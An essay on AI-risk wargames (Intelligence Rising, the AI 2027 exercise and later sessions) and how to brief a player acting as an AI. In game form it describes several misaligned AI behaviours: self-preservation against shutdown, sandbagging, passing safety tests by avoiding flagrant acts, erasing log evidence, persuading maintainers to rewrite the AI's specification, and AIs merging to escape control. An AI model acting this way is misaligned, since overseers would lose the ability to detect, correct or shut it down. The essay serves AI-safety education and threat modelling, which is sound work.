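Kokotajlo had hoped for much more from the original idea. Large numbers of players would red-team AI safety, attacking its plans to find the weak points, and would uncover new threat models and end the belief that people can always pull the plug. The format suits the search for new threat models, since a few people with a clear goal, a list of abilities and an evening to talk will probably think of attacks that a safety researcher hasn't. But the game is a poor test of whether those attacks would work, because success depends on dice and on a game master who may know no more about data-centre security than the players do.

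## Intelligence Rising: technology cards and two actions a turn

No one plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, unlike in The Treacherous Turn, where everyone except the game master does. Players run governments and technology companies that compete to build advanced AI, and cards represent the AI for most of the game. Intelligence Rising is still useful to anyone briefing an AI player because it combines cards, a cap on actions and room to improvise, and its designers have published what players did with them.

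### From free play to fixed rules

Shahar Avin got the idea in 2017 from a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute which, according to CSER, "did not end well". From 2018, he and others developed a free-form game in which players took almost any role, from health ministries to pressure groups, and did whatever they could think of. The game typically ended when someone built radically transformative AI, AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

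This freedom made it hard to learn from the games. Avin and colleagues say that results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works, and that the scenarios varied too much to show clear patterns. One ended with China preparing to found a small city on Mars. The designers also wanted to explore particular questions, such as when a company keeps its research secret, which might never come up in an unstructured game. In September 2019 they turned the role-play into a tabletop game with four teams, fixed resources and a set of technologies to research. CSER adds that the new rules let people with less expertise run a session.

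*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the free-form games, teams with neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate it had very few moves and tended not to affect the outcome much. An AI player who starts the game locked in a laboratory may have the same problem.

### One turn

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated and unsigned set of slides, contains the rules as players saw them. The four teams are the United States, China, the Chinese technology company Tencent and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, plus units of AI talent, which represent researchers. A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour, each covering two years of story time.

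The teams negotiate first, then decide what to research. Every turn, a team must assign all its talent, either to basic technologies or to the products and capabilities that those technologies make possible. The slides show three sample cards from the first level of language technology:

| Card | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| General Language Model | Technology | +1 talent |
| Prompt Continuation | Product | +1 budget |
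| Automated Propaganda | Capability | +1 soft power |

Suppose the Alphabet team has three units of talent and puts them all on General Language Model. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, each unit adds one die to the roll. On the slides, a 5 or 6 counts as a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance. If the dice come up 2, 3 and 5, Alphabet gets its language model and a fourth unit of talent. It can then try to develop Prompt Continuation and Automated Propaganda, or work towards the next technology.

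Each team also chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public. These actions are open-ended, so China might announce new spending on chip factories and secretly hack Alphabet's research. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and gives the results of secret ones in private.

The slides don't list what each action uses up. A team draws on the relevant score, such as cyber power for a hack, and the facilitator uses the scores and dice to decide the outcome, which can then raise or lower the scores. The firmest constraint is the number of actions, since a US team that uses both on winning the next election has none left for a treaty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the limit of two created an "attention economy".

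Players can attempt open-ended actions that the rules don't mention, and the facilitator decides how to test whether they succeed. If the US team tries to nationalise Alphabet, for example, the facilitator may require one check for opposition in Congress and another, against Alphabet's soft power, for the company's legal challenge.

After each round the facilitator adjusts a score for global stability. It starts at 7 out of 10 and often falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If it reaches zero, everyone loses. A team can win by keeping one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing a transformative AI.

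### Who speaks for the AI

The last level of the technology tree, which shows each technology's prerequisites, contains two transformative systems. One is artificial general intelligence, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of AI tools that together can do what a general intelligence could. When a team deploys either one, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but facilitators varied in how they judged the degree of safety. If several teams deploy on the final turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending.

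No role in the published rules is an AI system, so the facilitator speaks for the AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the ending, the model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control and eventually wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. A facilitator can tell this story without a briefing for the AI, because the AI has no decisions to make before the roll. But players never get to question the system, catch it lying or bargain with it.

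Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying a transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about AI risk. This is weak evidence about real companies, because deployment comes at the very end of the game and offers a chance of winning outright, so a player who gambles doesn't have to play through the consequences. In some games, players did agree to pause AI development earlier, and those games often went better.

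### Too many cards

The technology cards caused a different problem, because each new technology brought new products and capabilities. The list of possible projects therefore grew fastest for the teams that were doing well. Avin and colleagues saw this growth overwhelm players, who then chose at random, settled for the first acceptable project or fixed on one distant technology.

Avin and colleagues think the game's mechanics were partly responsible for the confusion, but that it may also be realistic. If AI speeds up AI research and progress stays unpredictable, real decision-makers may get new options faster than they can assess them. An organiser teaching officials about the pace of AI might therefore want them to feel overwhelmed, but one who wants an AI player to behave like a brilliant strategist would want to reduce the confusion so that the player doesn't choose at random.

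A printed list didn't stop other players from having their own ideas. They worked around the research system by proposing products that weren't on any card or founding new organisations. Avin and colleagues say only that some players were happy to do this, and they had run few games with the new rules, so nobody can say how common it was.

The designers later reduced the technology tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world, and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. CSER says such simplifications keep the game focused on its purpose and make it easier to evaluate. They would also help with overload, but the designers haven't published a comparison of players' choices before and after the change.

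### What the facilitators remembered

The 2025 study draws on a much larger set of games. Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, the three senior facilitators, reviewed 43 games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured elicitation, a planned procedure for drawing out what experts know. Saeri gave each facilitator a refresher on their own games, and each then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. The three then met to group their answers.

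The three facilitators wrote their answers separately, which gives some protection against one confident person shaping what the others remember. Their accounts still aren't independent, because they had been sharing lessons for years. They had also designed the game, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed its stories in particular directions. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the rest depends on memory. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and at least 39 games included someone who worked on AI or AI policy or was training to do so. The evidence is therefore better for striking events, such as a team attacking a rival to stop it from deploying an advanced AI, than for judgements about how imaginative players were.

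With that caution in mind, the facilitators' account suggests that some players struggled without a list of options, just as the long list of cards overwhelmed others. Government players could use their two policy actions however they liked, but they often had trouble thinking of inventive regulation. They mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and some were still working on misinformation when the companies were close to transformative AI.

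The designers added a "policy tree" in 2023, which gave policy some of the structure that research already had. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this tree out of their study, so we can't tell from it whether the tree helped. They noticed that people were often more creative when they played in the same room, because teammates argued over what to do. This suggests that a lone AI player may need more prompting than a team.

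The facilitators also saw teams in most games use underhand tactics in secret while publicly criticising others for unethical behaviour. The rules gave teams competing ways to win and a means of acting in secret, which was enough to prompt this deception. An AI player with a hidden goal probably doesn't need instructions on how to deceive either.

### An action menu for an AI player

All of this evidence comes from people playing humans, and the overload involved research projects, not secret plots, so any conclusion about an AI player is an inference.

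A short menu seems the best place to start. No experiment shows how short it should be, but about five moves would fit on one card and take a minute to read. Keeping the menu short is harder as the AI grows more capable, but players had trouble when the options multiplied. When Tern, the invented AI from the start of the report, becomes better at hacking, the facilitator could replace *break into a small company* with *break into a bank* instead of adding a line.

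Another problem was that some players fixed on one distant technology. If Tern's sheet includes *take control of every data centre* from the first round, its player may do the same. Hiding later abilities until they become available prevents this, but it also makes it harder for the player to plan ahead, even though the AI is supposed to plan better than people do. A compromise would be to tell the player roughly what the next version will be able to do and reveal the exact moves later.

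The AI should also be allowed moves that aren't on the menu. Players in Intelligence Rising invented their own even when they had cards, and a game about possible futures loses much of its value if the AI can only do what the designer expected. An unlisted move should use up an action like any other, so that it isn't a way round the limit. The facilitator can then ask which ability and which access Tern is using, and test the weakest part of the plan, much as the facilitators did with nationalisation. This takes time and knowledge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it hard to judge free-form actions on the spot, and their facilitators all had research backgrounds in AI or its risks. An organiser with less expertise might allow one unlisted move per round, or ask for unlisted moves in writing before the break.

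A menu may also steer the player, because a printed move can look like one the organisers want to see. If every line on Tern's card is an attack, its player will probably attack. The card should include some quiet moves, such as doing excellent work to earn more access.

The limit of two actions is harder to justify for an AI, because a president can attend to only so many things in a day, while an AI that runs many copies of itself could do hundreds. Some limit has to stay, since the other players still need their share of the facilitator's time. The briefing could explain that Tern is able to do more, but that a third secret operation would be too likely to attract attention. The rule that at least one action must be public suits an AI player because it gives the humans something to interpret each round.

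After teams in Intelligence Rising sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it is complying or trying to cheat. Usually at least one team tries, and cheating is harder if the teams have put more work into verification. A facilitator could ask the Tern player a similar question every round: *Did you follow your developers' orders?* The player can answer in one word, even without a clever plan, and the humans' chance of discovering disobedience would depend on their earlier spending on monitoring.

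## The AI 2027 exercise: values set by a dice roll

In Intelligence Rising, when a team deploys an advanced AI near the end of the game, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs an exercise in which the AI player rolls for the AI's values at the start and then has to act on them.

### The format

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, was running the exercise in 2024, before the forecast it now follows came out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists wargames among the things that informed its scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, there were more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of different people. The scenario now supplies the exercise's starting position and its pace of AI progress.

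The project reports more than 30 runs, with researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists among the players. A session suits 8 to 14 people and is meant to take four hours, although one participant remembered one that took more than six. Each round covers a few months of the story and takes half an hour, so a four-hour session has time for fewer than eight rounds once the facilitator has explained the rules and held a debrief.

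Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is running its own copy. The designers chose this moment because they think it is the last point at which their forecast is even somewhat robust. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves from then on.

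The late start probably gives the AI player something to do in the first round, because the AI is already speeding up its company's research and the humans want something from it at once. Its abilities then grow at the pace of the forecast, so the player doesn't have to argue for each new one.

The human roles include the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company. In the session Adler joined, one person also played the president's chief of staff and another played the entire AI safety field. One participant wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of depending on whatever quick rulings the facilitator had time to make. This limit must affect the AI player more than most, because the AI's cleverest plans are the hardest to judge in two minutes.

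### Two tables at The Curve

In November 2024, The Curve, a conference for people worried about AI and people who saw it differently, hosted two games of the exercise in parallel. The story was set in 2026 at the time. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, played the AIs in one game. A participant named Anton, who disagreed with most people at the conference much more strongly than the other guests did, played them in the other.

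Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played OpenAI in Kulveit's game. In practice, this meant doing what he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would do. Partway through, the US government's AI project absorbed the competing American efforts. Mowshowitz fought to lead it but lost on a die roll, and he spent the rest of the game as Elon Musk.

Mowshowitz gave alignment about as much attention as he thought Altman would. He took the alignment team's warnings seriously and gave it what it insisted on, but no more. His side tried to raise its concerns with the president, but the president's player was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Near the end, the humans agreed to pause AI development. Mowshowitz judged that the pause was too loose to work by then, and that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

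The game still ended well. Mowshowitz attributed this to the opening roll, which had given the AIs values close to "true morality". He compared these values to coherent extrapolated volition, an AI safety term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. He expected that the same decisions would have ended in disaster if the roll had made the AIs misaligned, which he considers much more likely in reality.

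He also came away believing that everyone would hand decisions to the AIs sooner or later. Each human player expects rivals to delegate and expects to lose if they don't do the same, so the AIs only need to seem helpful and aligned. This is close to what researchers call passive loss of control, and it happened even though an AI player could have schemed. For much of such a game, an AI player with excellent values and one with terrible values can make exactly the same moves, and the difference appears only once the humans can no longer take back what they have handed over.

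Running the same scenario with two groups at once would also make a good experiment. Instead of rolling dice, the organiser could secretly give one group's AI player good values and the other's bad ones, then have the groups compare their games in a joint debrief. The groups would differ in other ways too, but the players would see how much of their success they owed to the AI's values.

### A survivor's values

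In June 2025, Adler published an account in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* of an afternoon spent playing a "rogue artificial intelligence". The players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security, and a member of the team behind AI 2027 facilitated.

Adler, who played the AI, was first told to roll dice to determine its values. The result was bad for the humans. Whenever the AI had to choose between its own preservation and what was right for humanity, it was to put its own preservation first. It wasn't evil, though, and nothing in the values Adler describes told it to seize power.

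This briefing is short and quite usable. It ranks two aims and leaves the player free to be decent whenever they don't clash. An AI player with these values can help cure a disease or warn the president about a cyberattack without pretending. The aims conflict when somebody proposes to shut the AI down, and a skilled player will anticipate that and try to make sure nobody can. The other players therefore have some control over when the AI becomes dangerous, since threatening to switch it off may provoke the behaviour they fear.

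The instruction to preserve the AI doesn't say whether a successor counts as the same AI. The player will have to decide, because the AI in the exercise keeps getting better at training even more powerful AIs, and its company will want it to build a successor. If the successor counts as the same AI, building it is the best way to survive. If it doesn't, the player is helping to make a replacement and has good reason to stall. The briefing could settle this in a sentence, for example: *You count any system that shares your values as yourself.* An organiser might also leave the question open on purpose, so that the player has to worry about successors, as Kokotajlo wanted in his takeover game.

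China has its own copy of the AI from the stolen weights, so a facilitator can give that copy to a second player. Stories from the exercise mention a "western" AI player, which suggests that the two sides' AIs sometimes had separate players. If the copy is exact, both AIs should start with the same values, so one roll should cover them. A second roll makes sense only if Chinese engineers have retrained their version. Even with identical values, two AIs that each put their own survival first aren't natural allies, because either might sacrifice the other to save itself.

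### What the others can infer

The best argument for rolling dice is that it stops the other players from inferring the AI's values from its role. If the AI in a crisis game is always misaligned, everyone knows from the start to distrust whatever it offers and look for a way to shut it down. Real developers can't reason like this, because they don't know whether their system is misaligned, and they would lose a lot by giving up a trustworthy one.

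When a die roll sets the AI's values, good behaviour is only weak evidence that the AI is aligned. Suppose the AI gets good values on a 1 or 2 and bad values on a 3 to 6, so the chance of misalignment before play starts is 67%. These odds are invented, but the reasoning works for any others. The AI then spends the first round being helpful. An aligned AI would certainly do that, and a misaligned one might do it nine times in ten, since an open revolt that early would probably fail. The chance that this AI is misaligned falls to 64%, and after three helpful rounds it is still 59%. To learn more, the humans have to do something that aligned and misaligned AIs would respond to differently, such as offering the AI a secret chance to escape or paying for tools that can inspect its reasoning.

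Because the roll can make the AI aligned, players can also be wrong to distrust it, which couldn't happen if the AI were always misaligned. In one run of the exercise, which a participant describes second-hand, the western AI was aligned but the other players didn't know. Whenever the western powers tried to get more out of it, the AI player announced that the AI was sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below its ability. The others were horrified and took this as proof of misalignment. After the game, the AI player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with human-level AI.

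It also shows that a dice roll can't remove players' expectations. People who come to an exercise about AI going wrong will lean towards suspicion, whatever the odds. A facilitator can counter this by saying at the start that the AI may have good values, and roughly how likely that is.

Rolling dice for the AI's values avoids two problems that arise when the facilitator chooses them, though choosing would provide most of the same secrecy. People who play more than once might learn the facilitator's habits, and a facilitator who wants a dramatic afternoon will be tempted to choose misalignment every time. Dice protect against both problems only if no one but the AI player and the facilitator sees the result.

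### Whether one roll decides the outcome

Mowshowitz's game is the obvious evidence against the method. If the humans' decisions would have led to disaster with a different roll, their good ending was luck. Players who negotiate for four hours may reasonably object if a die rolled at the beginning mattered more than anything they did.

Mowshowitz didn't go quite that far. He thought the game could still have gone badly despite the favourable roll, and concluded that people have to protect winning positions as well as rescue losing ones. Well-meaning AIs don't prevent a war over Taiwan, for instance. The AI Futures Project says players have invaded Taiwan in some runs, and a few runs have escalated to a world war.

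Stories from other runs also suggest that the AI's values don't determine how the game goes. In one, every AI was misaligned, and they all refused to build much more powerful AIs because they doubted that they could control them, so bad values slowed the race, at least for a while. In another, the Trump administration had taken over the American company, and an AI with largely good values refused to work further on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A participant in that game thought the AI's starting values had been optimistic and the game unrealistic. The AI in that game had a mixture of values, which the project has explored further in later sessions.

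Nobody would have predicted the slowdown in the first game or the strike in the second from the dice alone. The AI's values seem to matter most after the humans have given up the ability to overrule it. If they keep that ability, the roll changes how hard their job is, but they can still affect the outcome. The objection therefore applies most strongly to groups that hand over all control, as Mowshowitz expects most groups to do.

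The dice roll harms what players learn more than it harms the game's fairness. In a hypothetical example, a reckless group always hands over control and so wins only when the AI is aligned, which happens one time in three. A careful group keeps control and wins 60% of the time whatever the AI's values. The careful group has the better policy, but if each group plays once, there is about a 13% chance that the reckless group wins and the careful one loses. A third of reckless groups would finish the game having seen trust in the AI work out well.

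Mowshowitz avoided this mistake because he knew the roll had been favorable and already thought such luck unlikely, but someone new to the subject might make it. The simplest correction is for the AI player to reveal the roll in the debrief, then describe what the AI would have done in the final round with the opposite values. In ten minutes, the group can learn which of its decisions were safe and which worked only because of the roll.

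Organisers can also let the players influence the odds, as Intelligence Rising does with safety research. The opening roll in the AI 2027 exercise comes before the players make any decisions, so they can't affect it. But Adler describes the roll as setting the values his AI would *start* with, and the AI goes on to help build stronger systems. A facilitator could call for another roll with each new generation and add a bonus for every round in which the company put real resources into alignment. The players would then have a reason to put resources into safety before they knew whether they needed it. The drawback is that the AI player may have spent an hour on a plan that the new values make pointless.

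An organiser running an exercise for officials may do better to choose the AI's values than to roll for them. The roll produces a friendly AI in a third of sessions, which is unsuitable if the officials have come to practise responding to a misaligned one. The organiser can still tell players only that the AI may or may not be aligned, though this works less well on people who attend twice.

One roll for the whole AI also leaves out a kind of failure that worries some participants. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* distinguishes between all copies of a system turning on people at once and one person's copy going wrong, for example because it misreads a command or is told to go rogue. The writer regards the second case as practically certain unless something else kills everyone first or the world changes course. A facilitator could include it by rolling each round to see whether a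 single copy goes astray. The AI player would then have to choose whether to help catch the copy, ignore it or quietly join it.

### What the AI players didn't try

The dice roll determines what the AI wants but not how the player should pursue it. Mowshowitz thought the AIs were the most challenging role in the game, and players may have found it hard to make full use of the role, judging by a criticism of the AI 2027 forecast.

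In the more hopeful of the forecast's two endings, the company catches its misaligned AI, Agent-4, and locks the memory its copies share. A critic asked why Agent-4 would let this happen. It was better than the humans at cybersecurity, helped defend the company's network and had good reason to expect to be caught. The critic suggested several precautions Agent-4 could have taken well before then.

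One of the designers called this the best objection the team had received. The designer replied that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much weaker at office politics, that the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see, and that an earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. The critic's precautions were plausible, although perhaps not as safe as the critic thought. But none of them had happened in the team's wargames, and the designer conceded that the players may have lacked imagination.

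This concession limits what anyone can conclude from the exercise. When no AI player tries a certain plan in a couple of dozen games, the plan may be bad, or the players may not have thought of it in the half hour they had before answering the president. The record of play doesn't show which explanation is right. It is much better evidence about what players did do, such as handing control to AIs that seemed helpful, because that required no special insight.

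The exercise and the forecast influence each other, which makes the problem worse. The wargames helped inform AI 2027, so a move that no AI player thought of is less likely to appear in it. Later AI players may well have read AI 2027, and could copy Agent-4 when playing a misaligned AI, including its passivity. A briefing could warn them directly: *Agent-4 is one guess about a system like you. You may be more careful than it was.* Giving the AI player more help with planning is a separate problem that a better dice roll wouldn't solve.

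### What organisers can get hold of

There is no known published copy of the exercise's rules or of the table that turns a dice roll into a set of values. Organisers can use a form from the AI Futures Project to ask to run the exercise themselves or to have the project run it for them. Readers of AI 2027 have publicly asked for a link to the rules, and one who wanted to help turn the exercise into an online game complained that the website's description had very little about how the game works. The online version was meant to reach millions of people without facilitators by having language models play the other characters, and its software would need exact odds for every set of values.

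Outside groups have been able to run the original exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings ran it once unchanged to understand how it worked, then rewrote it for animal advocates. In September 2025, 19 animal movement leaders played a version in Warsaw, completing four rounds in three hours. Sentient Futures published its materials, including the starting scenario, a player cheat sheet, slides explaining the rules and a set of probability cards for each player.

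These are useful for running rounds of this kind, but they are a poor guide to briefing an AI player. Sentient Futures lists roles for governments, AI companies, meat and alternative-protein companies, campaigners, funders and the media, but none for an AI system. The arrival of human-level AI was announced after the second round, and the players never had to consider its goals. Sentient Futures reports that its runs all ended in escalation between the United States and China, whereas the AI Futures Project says that every run of the original is different. The dice may account for some of that variety, but Sentient Futures had also changed the scenario and most of the cast.

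An organiser who wants to copy the opening roll therefore has to write the table, and its odds will imply how likely misalignment is. Mowshowitz would presumably give good values a small share of the results, and other players would object. It helps to show everyone the odds before the game but keep the result secret, so that players who think the odds are wrong can say so in the debrief and don't mistake a single roll for a forecast.

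## Later AI Futures Project sessions: mixed goals, a written specification and many copies

In later sessions of its exercise, the AI Futures Project let the AI player draw a mixture of good and bad values. A real AI system might absorb some of its developers' intentions and miss others, so it is crude to assume its values would be wholly good or wholly bad.

One participant described two of these sessions, each of which also changed a human role. The first was based on a scenario similar to one called Plan A. In it, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one, and it would accept neither the risk of human extinction nor American dominance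 through AI. The other players, including those playing the leading AI companies and Europe, acted as they expected those groups to act in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The name Plan A suggests that the sessions took place in late 2025 or 2026. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) used the name in October 2025 for a future with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses it for a recommendation that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* was public by 3 August 2026, when Kokotajlo discussed it with Lawfare, but the project had spent a year on it, so the first group may have played from a draft.

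The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so the participant didn't reveal who played which role. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether the account of the AI's motives comes from the person who played the AI or from an opponent.

### Drawing a mixture

In Optimal China, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a probability distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The resulting AI strongly sought power but kept within some ethical limits. It also partly wanted to follow its specification, the document in which its developers set out how it should behave.

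There is no known published list of the goals or their odds, but an organiser could make a simple version with cards. Suppose Tern's facilitator writes six aims, three that the developers intended (such as honesty) and three that they didn't (such as gaining influence). The player draws two and ranks them in the order drawn. Of the 30 possible results, six contain only intended aims, six only unintended ones and 18 one of each, so Tern has a mixture 60% of the time. An organiser who wants fewer mixtures can add ready-made pairs to the deck.

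The ranking of Tern's goals matters as much as the goals themselves. If Tern puts influence above honesty, it will lie whenever a lie gains it influence, but if it puts honesty first, it will seek influence only by honest means. The second version is closer to the AI in Optimal China, whose ethics limited how it could pursue power. An organiser could weight the goals instead of ranking them, so that Tern tells a small lie for a large gain, but the player would then have to judge every case while others wait.

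Mixed goals, like the ranked values in Adler's game, give players plenty they can do honestly, which helps those who are bad at lying. If the AI wants both to cure diseases and to run the health ministry, its player only has to hide the second goal.

### Tests for the wrong behaviour

The American companies in the story tested their AI but didn't find the misalignment. They mainly checked for flagrant acts, which this AI wouldn't have committed because of its ethical limits, so it could pass the tests without deceiving anyone.

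As a made-up example, suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned, flagrantly misaligned or a quiet power-seeker. The company's test catches 90% of flagrant cases but no quiet ones, and never fails an aligned AI. If the AI passes, the chance that it is aligned rises from 33% to 48%, as does the chance that it is a quiet power-seeker, while the chance that it is flagrantly misaligned falls to 5%. The company is right to feel somewhat safer, but repeating the test would miss almost all the remaining danger.

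The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is hard to build situations in which an AI would show them. The participant had no solution to this problem.

Tests fail for another reason in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a written scenario in which several American companies are close to the lead. The US government orders two rival AIs, Agent-4 and Elara-3, to examine each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The human scientists can't tell which AI to believe. The government eventually decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down, but by then China has a stolen copy.

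Better-protected logs would have helped against Agent-4 but not against the AI in Optimal China, which had done nothing flagrant for a log to record. A facilitator can let players discover this difference by asking the company's team exactly what it is testing for before giving a result. *You test whether Tern will copy itself to an outside server. It doesn't.* This answer is true, and the team has to decide how much it proves. If the facilitator announces only that Tern has passed its safety tests, the team doesn't have to consider what it didn't test for.

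The story shows that a short list of ethical limits can make an AI character harder to catch, but it is not evidence of how often real tests would miss such an AI.

### OpenAI's Model Spec as a briefing

The group used the then-current version of OpenAI's Model Spec to decide what following the specification would mean. OpenAI publishes this document to explain how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. To the extent that the AIs in the game wanted to follow the specification, principles such as human rights came before obedience to the system prompt.

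A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any conversation or task begins. It might tell the model that it works on a bank's help desk or belongs to a team designing the next model. Under the ranking, an AI told to write propaganda for its company's chief executive should check whether the order violates anyone's rights and, if it doesn't, write the propaganda.

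A published specification gives an organiser several pages of ready-made instructions that the human players can also read. In most crisis games, the facilitator sets the AI's orders. Here, a player in the government role can quote the document to the AI and ask why it isn't complying. But a company writes its specification mainly for the work it expects its models to do, so the AI player may find little guidance for when two groups of executives both claim to run the company. The specification also describes the developers' goals, which the AI in this game only partly shared, so its player still needed the drawn goals to know when to depart from the text.

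The second priority had a large effect on the human players. During a power struggle at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt. If Tern obeys its prompt within the limits of human rights, whoever edits the prompt can redirect the whole workforce of AIs. For example, if the board dismissed the chief executive, a loyal engineer in the server room could add the line *Take instructions only from the chief executive*, and the AIs would no longer work for the board.

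Space Station 13 has a similar contest, since crew members can upload new laws to the station's AI. A malfunctioning AI there ignores those laws in favour of its secret objective, whereas the AI in Optimal China had some real wish to obey, which gives players a reason to compete for control of the prompt. Tern can also subtly influence that contest by staying within its orders while helping whichever side is likely to write the prompt it prefers.

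The Model Spec therefore lets a game with one AI role cover both loss of control and concentration of power, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare he ranks first and second among the problems with superintelligence. His most extreme example of a company abusing its power is a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly promotes the political views of the company's leaders. A facilitator could add this to the game by letting the company's team write a secret system prompt. The AI would then have a hidden agenda from some of the humans, and the AI player would have to decide whether the agenda violates a higher principle and, if so, whether to expose it.

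The specification can also change during play. The participant concluded that a misaligned AI can become dangerous through persuasion even if it follows its specification and accepts correction. The AI advises the people who maintain the document, they come to share its views, and they rewrite the document to match. The AI can then pursue its own values by obeying the specification. An organiser who uses a specification as a briefing should therefore decide who may amend it and keep a dated copy of each version, so that people at the debrief can trace who suggested each change.

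This route depends on how persuasive the facilitator allows the AI to be. The participant thought an AI could effectively take over by persuasion early in the game, when it was very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. Past a certain level of ability, everyone with strategic influence needs an AI adviser, and the AIs can use any quarrel between humans to advance their goals. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game.

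### How many AIs to represent

The AI player in Optimal China ran several AIs with different system prompts, and the AIs often came into conflict. A reader of the participant's account thought that the game still had far too few AIs, and that even four was a severe simplification. The reader expected thousands or millions of AIs, all equally intelligent and each with its own goals. In the reader's view, a future AI will get most of its goals from its system prompt and the software around it, while the specification mainly sets limits, so copies of one model with different prompts count as different AIs.

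A participant replied that the game world did contain that many, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. All the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, with perhaps a few variants designed to work together. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions held around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The participant argued that, as a first approximation, the game could represent one to four factions and many minor AIs that can cause trouble and raise alarms but have little power.

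The two sides were partly counting different things. A million AIs can have a million goals while five groups own nearly everything, and in a struggle for control the owners matter most. Kokotajlo expects a similar concentration in reality. He reckons that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. But the 90% figure describes a world the players and designers invented, so it can't show how real computing power will be divided. Resources also aren't all that matters in a game about deception, because a minor AI with no money can ruin a plot by publishing one true document.

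The number of powerful AIs can also change during a game. In one phase of Optimal China, the public had no access to the best model, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, ordinary people had their own frontier AIs. These AIs didn't change the outcome, but they might have if the humans had agreed to a pause.

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page for a version of the game that begins in January 2028, lists "the AIs themselves" as one role alongside the US government, China and others. Participants are to act as their actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives. Someone who plays several AIs needs to know those things for each of them. The briefing could have one part that applies to every copy and a line for each faction:

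| | Tern at the company | Tern at the defence ministry | All other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Gain influence; never kill or tell a direct lie | The same | The same |
| System prompt | Speed up the company's research | Protect the country's networks, even from the company | Thousands of different tasks |
| Share of computing power | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Can read | The company's messages | Military intelligence | Whatever their users show them |

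These entries are invented, but they create a conflict as soon as the ministry asks to inspect the company's servers. The briefing must also specify whether each copy wants influence for itself or for Tern as a whole. If the copies want it for Tern, the two large factions will probably cooperate in secret while pretending to disagree in public.

One person playing both sides of a negotiation can't bargain convincingly, because they know the worst offer each side would accept. This is a serious limit if the organisers want AIs to make deals. In the scenario about competing AIs, the AI Futures Project treats each AI as a single actor, however many copies it has. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it so that it can seek an alliance with Deep-1, the leading Chinese AI. The two then merge into a joint entity of several hundred thousand copies, with both AIs embedded throughout the Chinese company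 so that neither can betray the other. Two players could act out this negotiation with real suspicion on both sides. They could also play the scene in which Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other, which would be pointless if the examiner already knew the other AI's goals. The simplest compromise is to give a second player any AI that has to negotiate and leave the minor ones to the facilitator.

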